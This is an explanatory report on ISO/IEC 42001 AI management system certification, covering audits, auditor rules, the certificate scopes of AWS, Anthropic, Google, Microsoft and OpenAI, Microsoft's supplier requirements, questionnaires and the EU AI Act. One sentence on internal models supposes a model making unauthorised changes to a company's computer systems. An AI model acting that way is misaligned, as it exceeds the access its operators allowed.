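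The certificate itself is short. Besides the scope, the version of the statement of applicability and the notice about labelling, it has to give:

- the company's name and location, and the sites it covers
- the edition of the standard and an identification code
- the dates on which it takes effect and expires
- the certification body's name, address and mark, and an authorised signature

Annex C of ISO/IEC 42006 contains a template. The required contents don't include the company's risk criteria, its test results or the nonconformities the auditors found.

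### After the certificate

The certification body must do a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year before the renewal year, with the first within 12 months of the certification decision. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a surveillance audit takes a third as long as the initial audit, often two to five days or more. For the company that started with 17.5 auditor days, that would be about 6 auditor days.

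A surveillance audit can cover only part of the management system. The auditors always look at internal audits, management reviews, complaints, changes, progress towards objectives and the correction of earlier nonconformities. They also check how the company advertises its certificate. They choose other areas so that they cover a representative part of the scope over time. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certification body to adapt its programme to risks from the AI systems.

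Between audits, the company has to report without delay anything that may affect its ability to keep meeting the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, changes of key staff and major changes to the management system, but not new AI models. A frontier developer that releases a much more capable model under its existing procedures could reasonably conclude that it can wait until the next audit to report the release.

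In the third year, the certification body audits the company against the whole standard again and reviews its record since certification. The company must correct any major nonconformity before its certificate expires. Otherwise the certificate lapses, although the certification body can restore it within six months once the outstanding work is complete. After six months, the company must repeat at least stage 2.

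The certification body must suspend a certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses required audits. The company can also ask for a suspension. A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid, in most cases for no more than six months. If the company doesn't fix the problem in time, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope. A company with two certified AI services could therefore lose certification for only the one that failed.

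An accident doesn't automatically lead to suspension. If the shop's chatbot gave disastrous advice to thousands of customers, the certification body would have to consider what this meant for the management system. If a customer complained to the certification body, it would have to examine whether the system was effective. It could also visit the shop at short notice or unannounced. But the shop could keep its certificate if it had followed its procedures and responded properly.

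### Who can be an auditor

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires competent auditors but leaves most AI-specific details to the certification body. ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum requirements. Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors also need recent experience auditing management systems and 24 hours of training that covers AI management system audits. The team as a whole must know every control in Annex A, along with subjects such as data quality, bias and impact assessment.

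One year of AI-related work does little to prepare an auditor to judge a frontier developer's evaluations. The certification body must set further criteria for the client's technical area, and auditors must know the risks of the client's business sector. The certification body could use these rules to put an expert in biological weapons or cyberattacks on the team, but ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't mention either subject.

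Lead auditors need experience from at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits under an experienced auditor. Few people had this when ISO published the rules in 2025, so it allowed three information security audits to count instead until the end of 2027.

Accreditation bodies check whether certification bodies meet these rules. If a certification body is already accredited for other management systems, Accredia spends one day reviewing documents and two days at the body's office, then watches its auditors carry out one audit. After that, Accredia visits the office every year but has to watch only one more audit in each accreditation cycle. It may look more closely if it receives complaints or if public buyers start to ask for the certificate in many tenders.

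### The first certificates came before the rules

ANAB accredited the American certification body Schellman in September 2024, ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. ISO's members didn't begin voting on the final draft until February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Accreditation bodies had to work without the final text until it was published, and Accredia, for instance, ran pilot projects. Japan did not make the text a national standard until 20 August 2026 (JSA, *JIS Q 42006:2026*, 2026).

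BSI issued its 2024 ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation from ANAB or UKAS, because both approved BSI later. The early audits may still have been good, since BSI had long experience with other management systems. But a buyer who receives one of these certificates should ask whether BSI has since reissued it under accreditation. Certificates from 2024 come up for renewal in 2027, when accredited certification bodies will have to apply the new rules.

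### Who pays, and what the buyer can see

The company seeking certification chooses and pays its auditor, can object to individual members of the audit team, and can switch to another certification body. ISO/IEC 17021-1 treats a certification body's finances as a possible threat to its impartiality and requires the body to show that commercial pressure doesn't affect its decisions. As a common safeguard, people who have advised a company don't take part in its audits for two years. Certification bodies also can't outsource ISO/IEC 42001 audits to another firm.

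These rules limit conflicts of interest, but the client still hires the auditor. Researchers have tested this arrangement in experiments with auditors in other fields. Accreditation is the main check on lenient auditing, and it depends on a few office visits and witnessed audits.

The buyer isn't a party to the contract between the supplier and the certification body, and sees very little of the audit's results. On request, the certification body must confirm whether a certificate is valid and state its scope, though in exceptional cases the supplier can have some of this information restricted. The certification body can't share the audit report without the supplier's written consent, so the buyer has to ask the supplier for it, as with the statement of applicability.

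The audit report is worth requesting. It has to name the parts of the company that the auditors examined, give the audit dates, list the findings and refer to the evidence for them. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires it to state whether the auditors did any of the work remotely. A buyer of the shop's chatbot service could learn that the auditors found a skipped test, and a buyer of a frontier developer's model could learn whether the auditors examined the team that runs dangerous-capability evaluations.

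## Which AI developers are certified, and for what?

AWS, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all say they hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but for different parts of their work. AWS announced its certificate for four cloud services, while OpenAI says its certificate covers its products and models. CEPA also names IBM as certified.

### Cloud services and office software

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and described itself as the first major cloud provider to announce an accredited one. The certificate covers Amazon Textract, which reads text from scanned documents, Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text, and Amazon Q Business, which answers employees' questions from their company's files. It also covers Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude.

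Bedrock matters most for catastrophic risk. If a customer used Claude on Bedrock to plan a cyberattack, AWS could close their account. But Anthropic trained Claude, tested it and decided to release it, and a certificate for AWS's management system doesn't cover Anthropic's work.

AWS names Schellman as the certification body on its ISO/IEC 42001 page and refers readers to the certificate for the services in scope. Customers can get the certificate through their AWS accounts. Patil, who manages compliance programmes at AWS, reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that AWS passed the audit in November 2025 with no findings. "No findings" presumably means the auditors raised no nonconformities, though a surveillance audit can leave out much of the management system.

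A certificate can cover a service but exclude part of it. *获得 ISO 和 CSA STAR 认证*, the Chinese version of a list that AWS updated in February 2026, shows which services AWS's certificates for seven ISO standards cover. The list includes Bedrock but excludes Bedrock Marketplace, a catalogue of additional models. It doesn't cover ISO/IEC 42001, so a buyer who uses Bedrock Marketplace has to check AWS's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for a similar exclusion.

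Google's scope is wider. Google Cloud lists Google Cloud Platform, which is a whole cloud business; Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Google Docs; and the Gemini app, Google's public chatbot. Google Cloud gives no date or certification body, but it directs readers to CertSearch, where a buyer can look up the certificate and see who issued it. Google Cloud doesn't mention Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the Gemini models.

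Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat as the services in scope. Copilot is an assistant that uses large language models in programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook. The overview doesn't give the certification date or name the certification body, but Microsoft says customers can review the certificate and audit report on its Service Trust Portal. This helps buyers, who normally have to ask a supplier for the audit report. The overview covers Microsoft 365, so a company that rents models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, needs to ask about Azure separately.

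### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025, two months after AWS, and described itself as one of the first frontier AI laboratories to be certified. Schellman issued the certificate under accreditation from ANAB. The announcement refers to "our AI management system" without naming a product, a model or a role. Anthropic posted the certificate on its Trust Center, a website for compliance documents.

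Schellman certified both Anthropic and AWS before ISO published ISO/IEC 42006. If Anthropic's certificate has the usual three-year term, it comes up for renewal in January 2028, and the auditors will then have to follow that standard.

Anthropic also lists the certificate on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API, and sends users of its consumer plans (Claude Free, Pro and Max) to a different page. The certificate may still cover those plans. The help page also lists Anthropic's SOC 2 reports and its arrangements for American health data, which mainly interest business customers, and Anthropic may have put the AI certificate there for the same reason. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records the certification but gives no scope, so it doesn't show whether the consumer plans are covered.

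According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, the company's AI management system covers its "consumer and business AI products and models", for which OpenAI acts as both AI producer and AI provider. This is the widest scope any of the five companies describes. It is wider than the scope of OpenAI's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security, which covers the OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI displays a badge reading "ISO 42001 Certified" but doesn't give the date or the certification body beside it.

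OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July 2026, shows which of eight business products fall within the scope of OpenAI's SOC 2 report and its ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701 certificates. The table has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, so a buyer can't use it to confirm that OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a particular product, such as the coding assistant Codex. The missing column is weak evidence of a gap in the certificate's coverage, because the table also has no column for PCI DSS, the payment-card security standard, which OpenAI lists among its other credentials.

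The table below compares what the five companies say about their certificates. "Not given" means the company's description omits the detail, though the certificate itself should contain it.

| Company | What the company says the certificate covers | Kind of scope | Date announced | Certification body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe | Cloud services | November 2024 | Schellman |
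| Anthropic | Its AI management system | Not given | January 2025 | Schellman |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Cloud services and finished products | Not given | Not given |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Finished products | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business products and models | Products and models | Not given | Not given |

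Companies can publish more than this. Oracle, which also used Schellman, has several AI management systems and lists the services under each. The system for its cloud AI services covers seven services, including Generative AI, Speech and Vision. For its health services, Oracle also states that it acts as both an AI provider and an AI producer.

A company can also publish the certificate itself online. Automation Anywhere, which sells software for automating office work, has done so with A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025). The certificate runs until 21 October 2028 and refers to version 1.2 of the statement of applicability, dated 4 June 2025, so a buyer knows which version of the statement to request.

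### Do the certificates cover training, testing and internal models?

A frontier developer makes many of its most important safety decisions before a customer sees the product. It chooses the training data, tests the model for dangerous capabilities and decides who inside the company can use it. A certificate for the finished product may cover little of this work.

OpenAI's wording gives the best reason to think that training is in scope, because it includes models and an AI producer's responsibility begins with design. A certification body that accepted this scope should have looked at how OpenAI develops its models. A buyer would need the audit report to find out how closely the auditors looked and whether they spoke to the people who run the training.

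Whether Google's and Microsoft's certifications cover model training depends on the scope the auditors accepted. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the scope to include all significant processes relevant to the AI system, and training the Gemini models is surely significant for the Gemini app. But a certified organisation can be one part of a larger company. If the scope includes only the team that runs the app, that team could treat Google DeepMind as a supplier whose documents it collects. The list of products doesn't show which scope the auditors accepted.

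Cloud providers rely on developers' documents for some models. Oracle offers models from other companies, notes that those companies often publish information about design, training and testing, and refers its customers to that information. This is reasonable for a model that Oracle didn't build, but a customer who wants to know about the training has to look beyond Oracle's certificate.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't make clear whether its certificate covers training. Anthropic says its policies and processes apply to the design, development and deployment of AI systems, which suggests that it does, but this describes the management system and isn't the scope statement. A buyer can get the certificate from Anthropic and also ask for the statement of applicability. If a frontier developer's statement excludes the controls on acquiring and preparing data, for example, the buyer should ask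 whether the auditors examined training at all.

All of these management systems probably include some testing before release, because Annex A has a control on verifying and validating AI systems, but the kind of testing matters. Microsoft could test whether Copilot summarises a contract correctly or shows employees files they aren't allowed to open, but neither test would reveal whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the key elements of its system but doesn't mention dangerous-capability evaluations there. OpenAI's scope covers the models themselves, so it should include tests of them, but the sentence describing the scope doesn't mention any particular test.

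The certificates are least clear about models that a company uses only internally. A developer may give a new model to its own engineers long before selling it, or may never sell it. Such a model can still do harm, for example if someone steals it or if it makes unauthorised changes to the company's computer systems.

AWS, Google and Microsoft describe their scopes as lists of services and products for customers, with no indication that internal models are included. OpenAI's wording is ambiguous. If "consumer and business" describes the models as well as the products, a model that OpenAI keeps for its own staff is outside the scope. If the phrase describes only the products, the scope could include every model OpenAI has. Anthropic's scope is also unclear on this point from its announcement. A buyer could ask the supplier whether the scope includes unreleased models that its staff already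 use.

### What the companies say the certificate proves

Anthropic ties its certificate to safety more closely than the others do. It hopes the certificate will give its partners and the public further assurance of its "strong commitment to AI safety". It says the certification builds on its earlier work, including its Responsible Scaling Policy and Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles.

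Anthropic doesn't claim that Schellman assessed the Responsible Scaling Policy and found it adequate, though a hurried reader could infer that from this. The auditors may well have read the policy, since it is one of Anthropic's main documents on AI risk, but their job was to compare Anthropic's arrangements with ISO/IEC 42001. The standard doesn't set the policy's capability thresholds or the safeguards that go with them.

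Anthropic also describes the certificate as independent validation that it has a "comprehensive framework" for identifying, assessing and mitigating potential risks. Most of this is fair, because the standard requires a company to assess and treat its AI risks, but "comprehensive" is harder to justify from the certificate alone. An auditor can confirm that the framework meets the standard's requirements within the scope, but Anthropic proposed that scope and wrote the risk criteria.

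AWS makes a more modest claim, that an independent third party has validated that it is "taking proactive steps" to manage AI risks and opportunities. Microsoft says its certificate gives customers additional assurance about how the company applies its Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for AI. OpenAI describes what its management system covers but does not specifically say what the certificate proves.

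Several companies write as if the certificate applied to their products. Google says that its cloud platform, Workspace and the Gemini app "are certified". Menhinick and Faini (2026) refer to Oracle's "certified AI services" in *Advancing Responsible AI for Enterprise Customers (Oracle ISO/IEC 42001 Certification)*. This is shorthand, but the certificate that A-LIGN issued to Automation Anywhere states that it in no way implies certification of the company's products, processes or services.

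Customers don't become certified by using a certified supplier. AWS and Microsoft explain that a customer can use their certificates to support its own certification but still needs an audit of its own organisation. Menhinick and Faini go a little further and say that Oracle's customers "inherit key elements" of its management system, such as methods for assessing risk. A hospital that uses Oracle's software would still have to set its own risk criteria and assess how the software affects its patients.

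### Other developers and the worldwide total

CEPA doesn't mention Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba in its article, but the article isn't a register, so any of them could hold a certificate. A buyer can search CertSearch for the company's legal name and, if nothing comes up, ask the company whether it has an unaccredited certificate or one in a subsidiary's name. Certification is voluntary, and a developer without it may have good safety controls.

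Estimates of the number of certified organisations are rough. Aventra Group, a Malaysian technology company, says in a press release (LiveNews.co.nz, *Among the Giants*, 2026) that fewer than 400 organisations worldwide hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification. It gives no source, and it has an interest in a low number because it had just been certified itself. NovelVista, which sells training courses, reports an estimate of about 350 by mid-2026, based on industry compilations. Such compilations can easily miss companies that never announced their certificates, so the real total may be higher.

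The ISO Survey, an annual count of management-system certificates, is a better source. Global ACI, the accreditation bodies' organisation, published the latest edition, *ISO Survey 2025*, in October 2026 and reports that it is the first to cover ISO/IEC 42001. It counts only certificates that were valid on 31 December 2025 and came from accredited certification bodies, so it leaves out any issued in 2026. Because it counts certificates rather than companies, a company with several AI management systems, such as Oracle, could appear more than once.

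ISO/IEC 42001 certification is still rare compared with certification to older standards. The survey found 1,611,729 valid ISO 9001 certificates for quality management, or about 4,000 for every organisation in Aventra's estimate.

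## Who asks for the certificate, and what does it satisfy?

If the estimates of a few hundred certified organisations are roughly right, a buyer who insists on ISO/IEC 42001 rules out nearly every AI supplier in the world. Most buyers have good reason to do something milder. There are four main ways to use the certificate in a purchase:

| Use of the certificate | What happens to a supplier without it |
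|---|---|
| Condition of purchase | It can't get the contract |
| Accepted substitute for another assessment | It has to pass the other assessment |
| Scored item in a tender | It loses points, which it can make up on price or quality |
| Question that informs | It answers no, and the reviewer decides how much that matters |

Someone who says that a company "requires ISO 42001" may mean any of these four uses. Microsoft, which publishes unusually detailed rules for its own suppliers, has used the certificate in two of them. From September 2024 until March 2026, it made the certificate a condition of purchase for some AI services. It now accepts the certificate in place of an independent assessment, and its general rules no longer require any AI supplier to hold one.

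### How Microsoft approves an AI supplier

Microsoft's Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance (SSPA) programme covers suppliers worldwide that handle the company's personal or confidential data or use AI systems in their work for it. A new supplier can't start work until it has completed the programme's tasks, according to Microsoft's *SSPA* page. The rules are in a document called the Data Protection Requirements, which has sections A to K, and Section K covers AI.

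Suppose the furniture shop starts selling its refund chatbot to other companies, and a team at Microsoft wants it for an online store. The shop first fills in a profile that states what work it wants to do and whether it will provide AI. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), version 12, has two categories of AI supplier. A publisher develops, owns, manages or controls an AI system that it provides to Microsoft. A deployer integrates, hosts or runs AI systems for Microsoft, including systems that someone else built. The shop built its chatbot on a rented model, so it could be both.

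Microsoft gives large language models and general-purpose AI models as examples of what a publisher might supply, so a frontier developer that sells to Microsoft has to meet the same Section K requirements as the furniture shop.

The shop then has 90 days to complete a self-attestation for Section K, in which an authorised employee answers each requirement and signs the result. It must also provide independent assurance, either by paying an outside assessor to check it against Section K or by submitting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

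The certificate replaces only the assessment of Section K. The shop still has to complete the self-attestation and meet the privacy and security rules in the other sections. If the chatbot runs as an online service and handles customers' personal data on Microsoft's behalf, those sections need independent assurance too. The shop could cover them with ISO/IEC 27001 for security and ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy. A small supplier might end up with three certificates, or choose one assessor to check everything.

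Once the shop has finished, its status turns green and the order can go through in Microsoft's purchasing software. If it misses the 90-day deadline for the self-attestation, its status turns red and Microsoft can't process new purchase orders that fall under the programme. The programme's staff aren't authorised to extend the deadline. A supplier that changes its profile and leaves the resulting tasks unfinished for 90 days also gets a red status, and may lose its account in Microsoft's payment system. Since version 12, Microsoft may also give a red status to a supplier that fails to provide evidence or to answer questions about an incident.

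These penalties are serious for a company that depends on Microsoft. But a supplier without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can avoid them by passing the assessment. It can also withdraw the AI part of its profile and keep its other work.

### What Section K asks for

Version 12 of Microsoft's Data Protection Requirements, dated March 2026, has 13 AI requirements. Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026) gives each a short name, such as "AI Risk Assessment" or "Failure of Intended Use". Several are close to requirements in ISO/IEC 42001. These require the supplier to make someone accountable for its AI systems, assess the systems' risks, monitor them, and have proper contracts with its own AI suppliers.

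Other requirements are more specific than anything in the standard. The supplier must define acceptable error ranges for each intended use, so the shop would have to give Microsoft a figure for wrong refund advice. The supplier's incident plan must state how long it takes to switch a feature off and to return the whole system to an earlier version. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a plan for telling users about incidents, but not these times.

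If the chatbot turns out to be unfit for refund questions, the shop must remove that use from its sales material, warn existing customers, and either fix the problem or discontinue the system. ISO/IEC 42001 would require the shop to correct a nonconformity and deal with the consequences, but would give it more freedom to decide how.

The supplier must also document its safeguards against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and against data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model through its training data. These are the requirements in Section K closest to catastrophic risk, because a jailbreak is one way for a criminal to get dangerous help from a model. But a supplier can document a safeguard that an expert would break within hours. None of the 13 requirements mentions dangerous-capability evaluations, weapons or the theft of a model.

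### When Microsoft made the certificate compulsory

Version 10 of Microsoft's Data Protection Requirements (DPR), which Microsoft (2024) dated October 2024, was the first to include AI requirements, and it had 18 of them. According to Schellman's *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements* (2024), this version took effect on 23 September 2024 and required any supplier whose AI service involved a "sensitive use" to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Other AI suppliers could choose an assessment instead.

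Microsoft defined a sensitive use as one where the foreseeable use or misuse of an AI system could have serious consequences for a person's legal position or opportunities in life, risk physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The standard's guidance on impact assessment covers largely the same harms.

The definition became easier to apply when Microsoft added examples. Version 11 of its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2025) listed credit scoring, university admissions, risk scores in criminal justice, medical diagnosis, mental health systems, the control of equipment, and synthetic media that could spread election disinformation. A supplier of any of these needed the certificate.

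A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might also have met the definition, since foreseeable misuse could cause physical injury. But nearly all of Microsoft's examples are systems built for a particular task that can harm the people they are used on. A frontier developer selling a general-purpose model for writing emails could reasonably have concluded that it had no sensitive use to declare.

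Microsoft dropped the rule in version 12. The table shows how the AI requirements changed:

| | Version 10 (2024) | Version 11 (2025) | Version 12 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements in Section K | 18 | 18 | 13 |
| Sensitive uses | Certificate compulsory | Certificate compulsory | No separate rule |
| Other AI services | Certificate or assessment | Certificate or assessment | Certificate or assessment |
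| Red teaming | Required | Required | No longer listed |

Version 12 is less strict with suppliers of sensitive services, but it covers more companies. In version 11, the AI rules applied only to publishers, and a company that just used Microsoft Copilot or another firm's AI could skip them. Under version 12, these deployers need independent assurance too. Microsoft doesn't explain in the guide why it stopped requiring the certificate. The wider coverage may be part of the reason, since few of the additional suppliers would have had one.

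An individual contract could still require the certificate. Microsoft warns suppliers that the group buying their services may set its own requirements, so a team buying medical software, for instance, could insist on ISO/IEC 42001.

### The requirement the certificate didn't cover

Red teaming means having testers probe a system for weaknesses. Versions 10 and 11 required suppliers to do this and to fix any vulnerabilities before deployment. Schellman compared the 18 requirements in version 10 with ISO/IEC 42001 and matched all of them except red teaming to clauses or controls.

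Schellman points out that red teaming would still help a company with the risk assessment, impact assessment and pre-deployment checks that the standard requires. But a company can meet those requirements with other kinds of testing.

Under Microsoft's general rules, a more sensitive service could therefore get less outside checking of its red teaming than a less sensitive one. Suppose one supplier sold Microsoft a tool for summarising meetings and chose the independent assessment. An outside assessor would have looked for evidence of red teaming. Another supplier sold a system for diagnosing patients, so it had to submit the certificate. It also had to state in its self-attestation that it did red teaming, but the audit behind its certificate needn't have checked this, though Microsoft could have asked for further evidence.

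Version 12 ended the mismatch by removing red teaming from the list. Suppliers must still document their safeguards against jailbreaks, and some will use red teaming to test them. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) records two other deleted requirements. One was to have a responsible AI programme, though suppliers still need documents describing such a programme as evidence for other items. The other was to disclose which demographic groups might get worse results. A new requirement forbids suppliers from using AI for prohibited practices in their work for Microsoft.

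### Does the certificate tell Microsoft as much as the assessment?

Microsoft accepts ISO/IEC 42001 because it considers the standard a close match for Section K. The two routes give it different information, though.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Section K assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The AI management system, within a scope the supplier proposes | The supplier's work for Microsoft |
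| Compared with | The standard | Each requirement in Section K |
| What Microsoft receives | The certificate | A signed table with an answer and remarks for each requirement |
| Evidence behind it | The audit report, if the supplier agrees to share it | The assessor's testing documents, on request |
| Who pays | The supplier | The supplier |

The assessment suits Microsoft better than the certificate does, because it covers the work Microsoft is buying and Microsoft can ask for the evidence. With the certificate, Microsoft has to check whether the scope includes the service it is buying.

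For information security, Microsoft requires a supplier of online software to submit an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers the service in its contract, and tells suppliers not to send a certificate for a data centre instead. Its guide contains no similar instruction for ISO/IEC 42001 and doesn't specify that the certificate must be accredited. Microsoft's reviewers may check both points anyway, but a supplier reading the guide wouldn't know that they mattered.

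The assessment also has weaknesses. The assessor checks whether the supplier's self-attestation is accurate. For each requirement, the assessor can enter only "Compliant", "Local Legal Conflict", "Contractual Conflict" or "Does Not Apply". None of these records a failure, because the supplier must correct every problem before submitting the document. Microsoft may learn about a corrected problem from the remarks, but finished assessments look much alike. The supplier also chooses the assessor, as it would choose a certification body.

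Assessors need enough technical training and knowledge to judge compliance, but Microsoft accepts accountants, ISO auditors and people with privacy qualifications. In version 11, only firms on Microsoft's list of preferred assessors could assess Section K. Schellman notes that Microsoft has since removed this restriction.

The furniture shop's choice will probably depend on its other customers. An assessment against Section K is useful only to Microsoft, while the shop can show an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to anyone. If Microsoft is its only large customer, the assessment may well be cheaper.

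### The shared questionnaires

Most buyers don't have a programme like Microsoft's, and many use a standard questionnaire instead, such as the EDUCAUSE toolkit for universities. The SIG questionnaire, from the American organisation Shared Assessments, covers many kinds of supplier risk and comes in three lengths, so a buyer can ask a low-risk supplier fewer questions.

The 2026 edition of the SIG questionnaire links its questions to ISO/IEC 42001. *SIG 2026*, by Mitratech, a software company that licenses the questionnaire, describes questions on the whole life of an AI system, from data collection and training to deployment and monitoring for bias. The edition makes AI governance a standard subject without adding a new area of risk.

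A link between a question and ISO/IEC 42001 shows the buyer which part of the standard deals with the same subject, but it doesn't require the certificate. Suppose a buyer asks the furniture shop how it monitors its chatbot after release. A certified shop can send the procedure it wrote for its auditors, but an uncertified shop may inform the buyer just as well by describing its monthly tests.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance for cloud computing, has a questionnaire specifically for AI. It released the current version, *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1*, on 23 June 2026. Suppliers use it to assess their own controls in areas such as governance, security, privacy and resilience. The questions follow the organisation's AI Controls Matrix, a list of controls for AI services.

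A supplier can publish its questionnaire answers in a public register through a programme called STAR for AI, so buyers can read them without sending their own questionnaire. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced the programme on 23 October 2025. Level 1 is a self-assessment with no outside audit. The supplier can also have software score its answers for an additional badge.

Level 2 adds an outside audit. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, when the level opened on 20 November 2025, a supplier needed both an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certification body and a completed questionnaire. The organisation called this an initial version, meant to meet an immediate need while methods for assessing AI developed.

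The Cloud Security Alliance has since opened other routes to Level 2. Its *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* lists ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both, or SOC 2, each with the AI questionnaire. A supplier can therefore reach Level 2 without an audit against ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate has become an accepted substitute, much as it did at Microsoft.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* also claims fairly little for the certificate. It says ISO/IEC 42001 "demonstrates the management system exists", and that the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix adds controls for AI and cloud security. The Alliance has an interest in presenting its matrix as a necessary addition, but the description matches what auditors check.

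Governments also have a questionnaire for developers of advanced AI. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, developers can publish voluntary reports on how they manage risk. The form isn't meant for purchasing, but it covers the certificate's subject and catastrophic risk separately. One question in OECD's *HIROSHIMA AI PROCESS VOLUNTARY REPORTING FRAMEWORK V2.0* has a box for aligning with outside frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 and another for having safeguards that apply once a model reaches "specific dangerous capability thresholds", so a developer could truthfully tick either one without the other.

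A corporate buyer who asks only about ISO/IEC 42001 gets the answer to the first of these questions.

### Points in a public tender

A public authority that buys AI through a tender can make the certificate a condition or give points for it. The difference can decide who wins. Suppose a city wants a chatbot for its library and offers 60 points for price, 35 for quality and 5 for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. (These numbers are invented.)

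| | Price | Quality | Certificate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified bidder | 50 | 30 | 5 | 85 |
| Uncertified bidder | 55 | 32 | 0 | 87 |

The uncertified bidder wins. If the certificate had been a condition, the city would have rejected that bid without reading it. If the certified bidder had scored 33 for quality, the 5 points would have won it the contract.

City officials can verify the certificate quickly, and losing bidders can't easily dispute the result. Judging each bidder's safety tests would take far more expertise. This is a sensible reason to ask for a certificate, but it also means the city can reward a bidder for having one even if none of its officials know what the auditors examined.

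In 2026 Accredia still described widespread public demand for the certificate as a possibility, so demand in Italian tenders was presumably not yet widespread.

### How strong is the demand?

Many of the claims that ISO/IEC 42001 is becoming mandatory come from firms that earn money when companies believe it. Certification bodies sell audits, consultants sell preparation, and software companies sell tools for managing questionnaires. Mitratech, for example, says that checking suppliers' AI is "now mandatory" and then offers its software. The SIG questionnaire does not make such checks mandatory, since a buyer can choose which questions to send or not use it at all.

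Schellman has sold both ISO/IEC 42001 audits and assessments against Microsoft's requirements. In 2024 it told suppliers about the new rule on sensitive uses. Its 2026 article on version 12 lists the places where Microsoft removed the term "sensitive uses", but doesn't mention that the certificate was no longer compulsory. A supplier who read only these two articles could easily believe that it still was.

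The sellers do know their market first-hand. *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (Manimbo and Sigman, 2026), written on behalf of the auditing firm Schellman, says that interest in certification "has surged". But a company may ask about certification because a customer required it, because a competitor has it, or because it read that certification would soon be mandatory.

Surveys of buyers are better evidence than sellers' impressions, though they may not cover the certificate itself. In September 2025, Ethisphere, a firm that promotes business ethics, and two partners reported on 136 organisations. Only 15% had AI clauses in their supplier codes of conduct, and only 14% had audited at least half of their suppliers. These figures come from *Enterprise AI Due Diligence*, an online guide for companies that sell AI to large businesses.

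Fifteen per cent of 136 is about 20 organisations. An AI clause in a code of conduct is also much less demanding than a certificate, since it might only require suppliers to use AI responsibly. Buyers could require ISO/IEC 42001 in individual contracts without mentioning it in a code of conduct, so the survey isn't conclusive, but it suggests that most buyers were at an early stage. The guide predicts that 70% will require evidence from suppliers by 2027. That would be a very fast change from 15%, and most kinds of evidence wouldn't be ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

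The number of certificates also suggests that few large companies have made ISO/IEC 42001 a condition of purchase. If many had, thousands of their suppliers would have needed it quickly, but estimates for mid-2026 were still in the hundreds. Certification takes time, so the number of certificates will lag behind demand, and demand could grow. But the two programmes with the clearest requirements, Microsoft's and the Cloud Security Alliance's, have both moved away from insisting on it.

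Under Microsoft's earlier rule, a frontier developer without the certificate could have lost the chance to supply Microsoft with a sensitive service. Microsoft's published rules don't show whether this ever happened. Under the present rule, a developer could pass the assessment instead of getting the certificate.

The question matters less for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which can all attach a certificate. Their customers are more likely to find that the certificate doesn't clearly cover the product they want. Buyers can use the certificate to exclude suppliers that haven't been through an audit, but a buyer choosing among these three learns little from asking for it, because it doesn't show which developer tests its models most thoroughly.

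### What the certificate does under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system. A provider is, roughly, a company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or judges whether people qualify for credit. The quality management system must cover, among other things, compliance with the Act, testing, data management, monitoring after the sale, and reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

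Companies can show compliance more easily by following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. This means authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence that it doesn't.

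ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. Its adoption as a European standard in March 2026 didn't change this, because a European standard gives that presumption only after the Commission has published its reference. The same condition applies to EN 18286, a separate standard that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published in July 2026 for the quality management system the Act requires.

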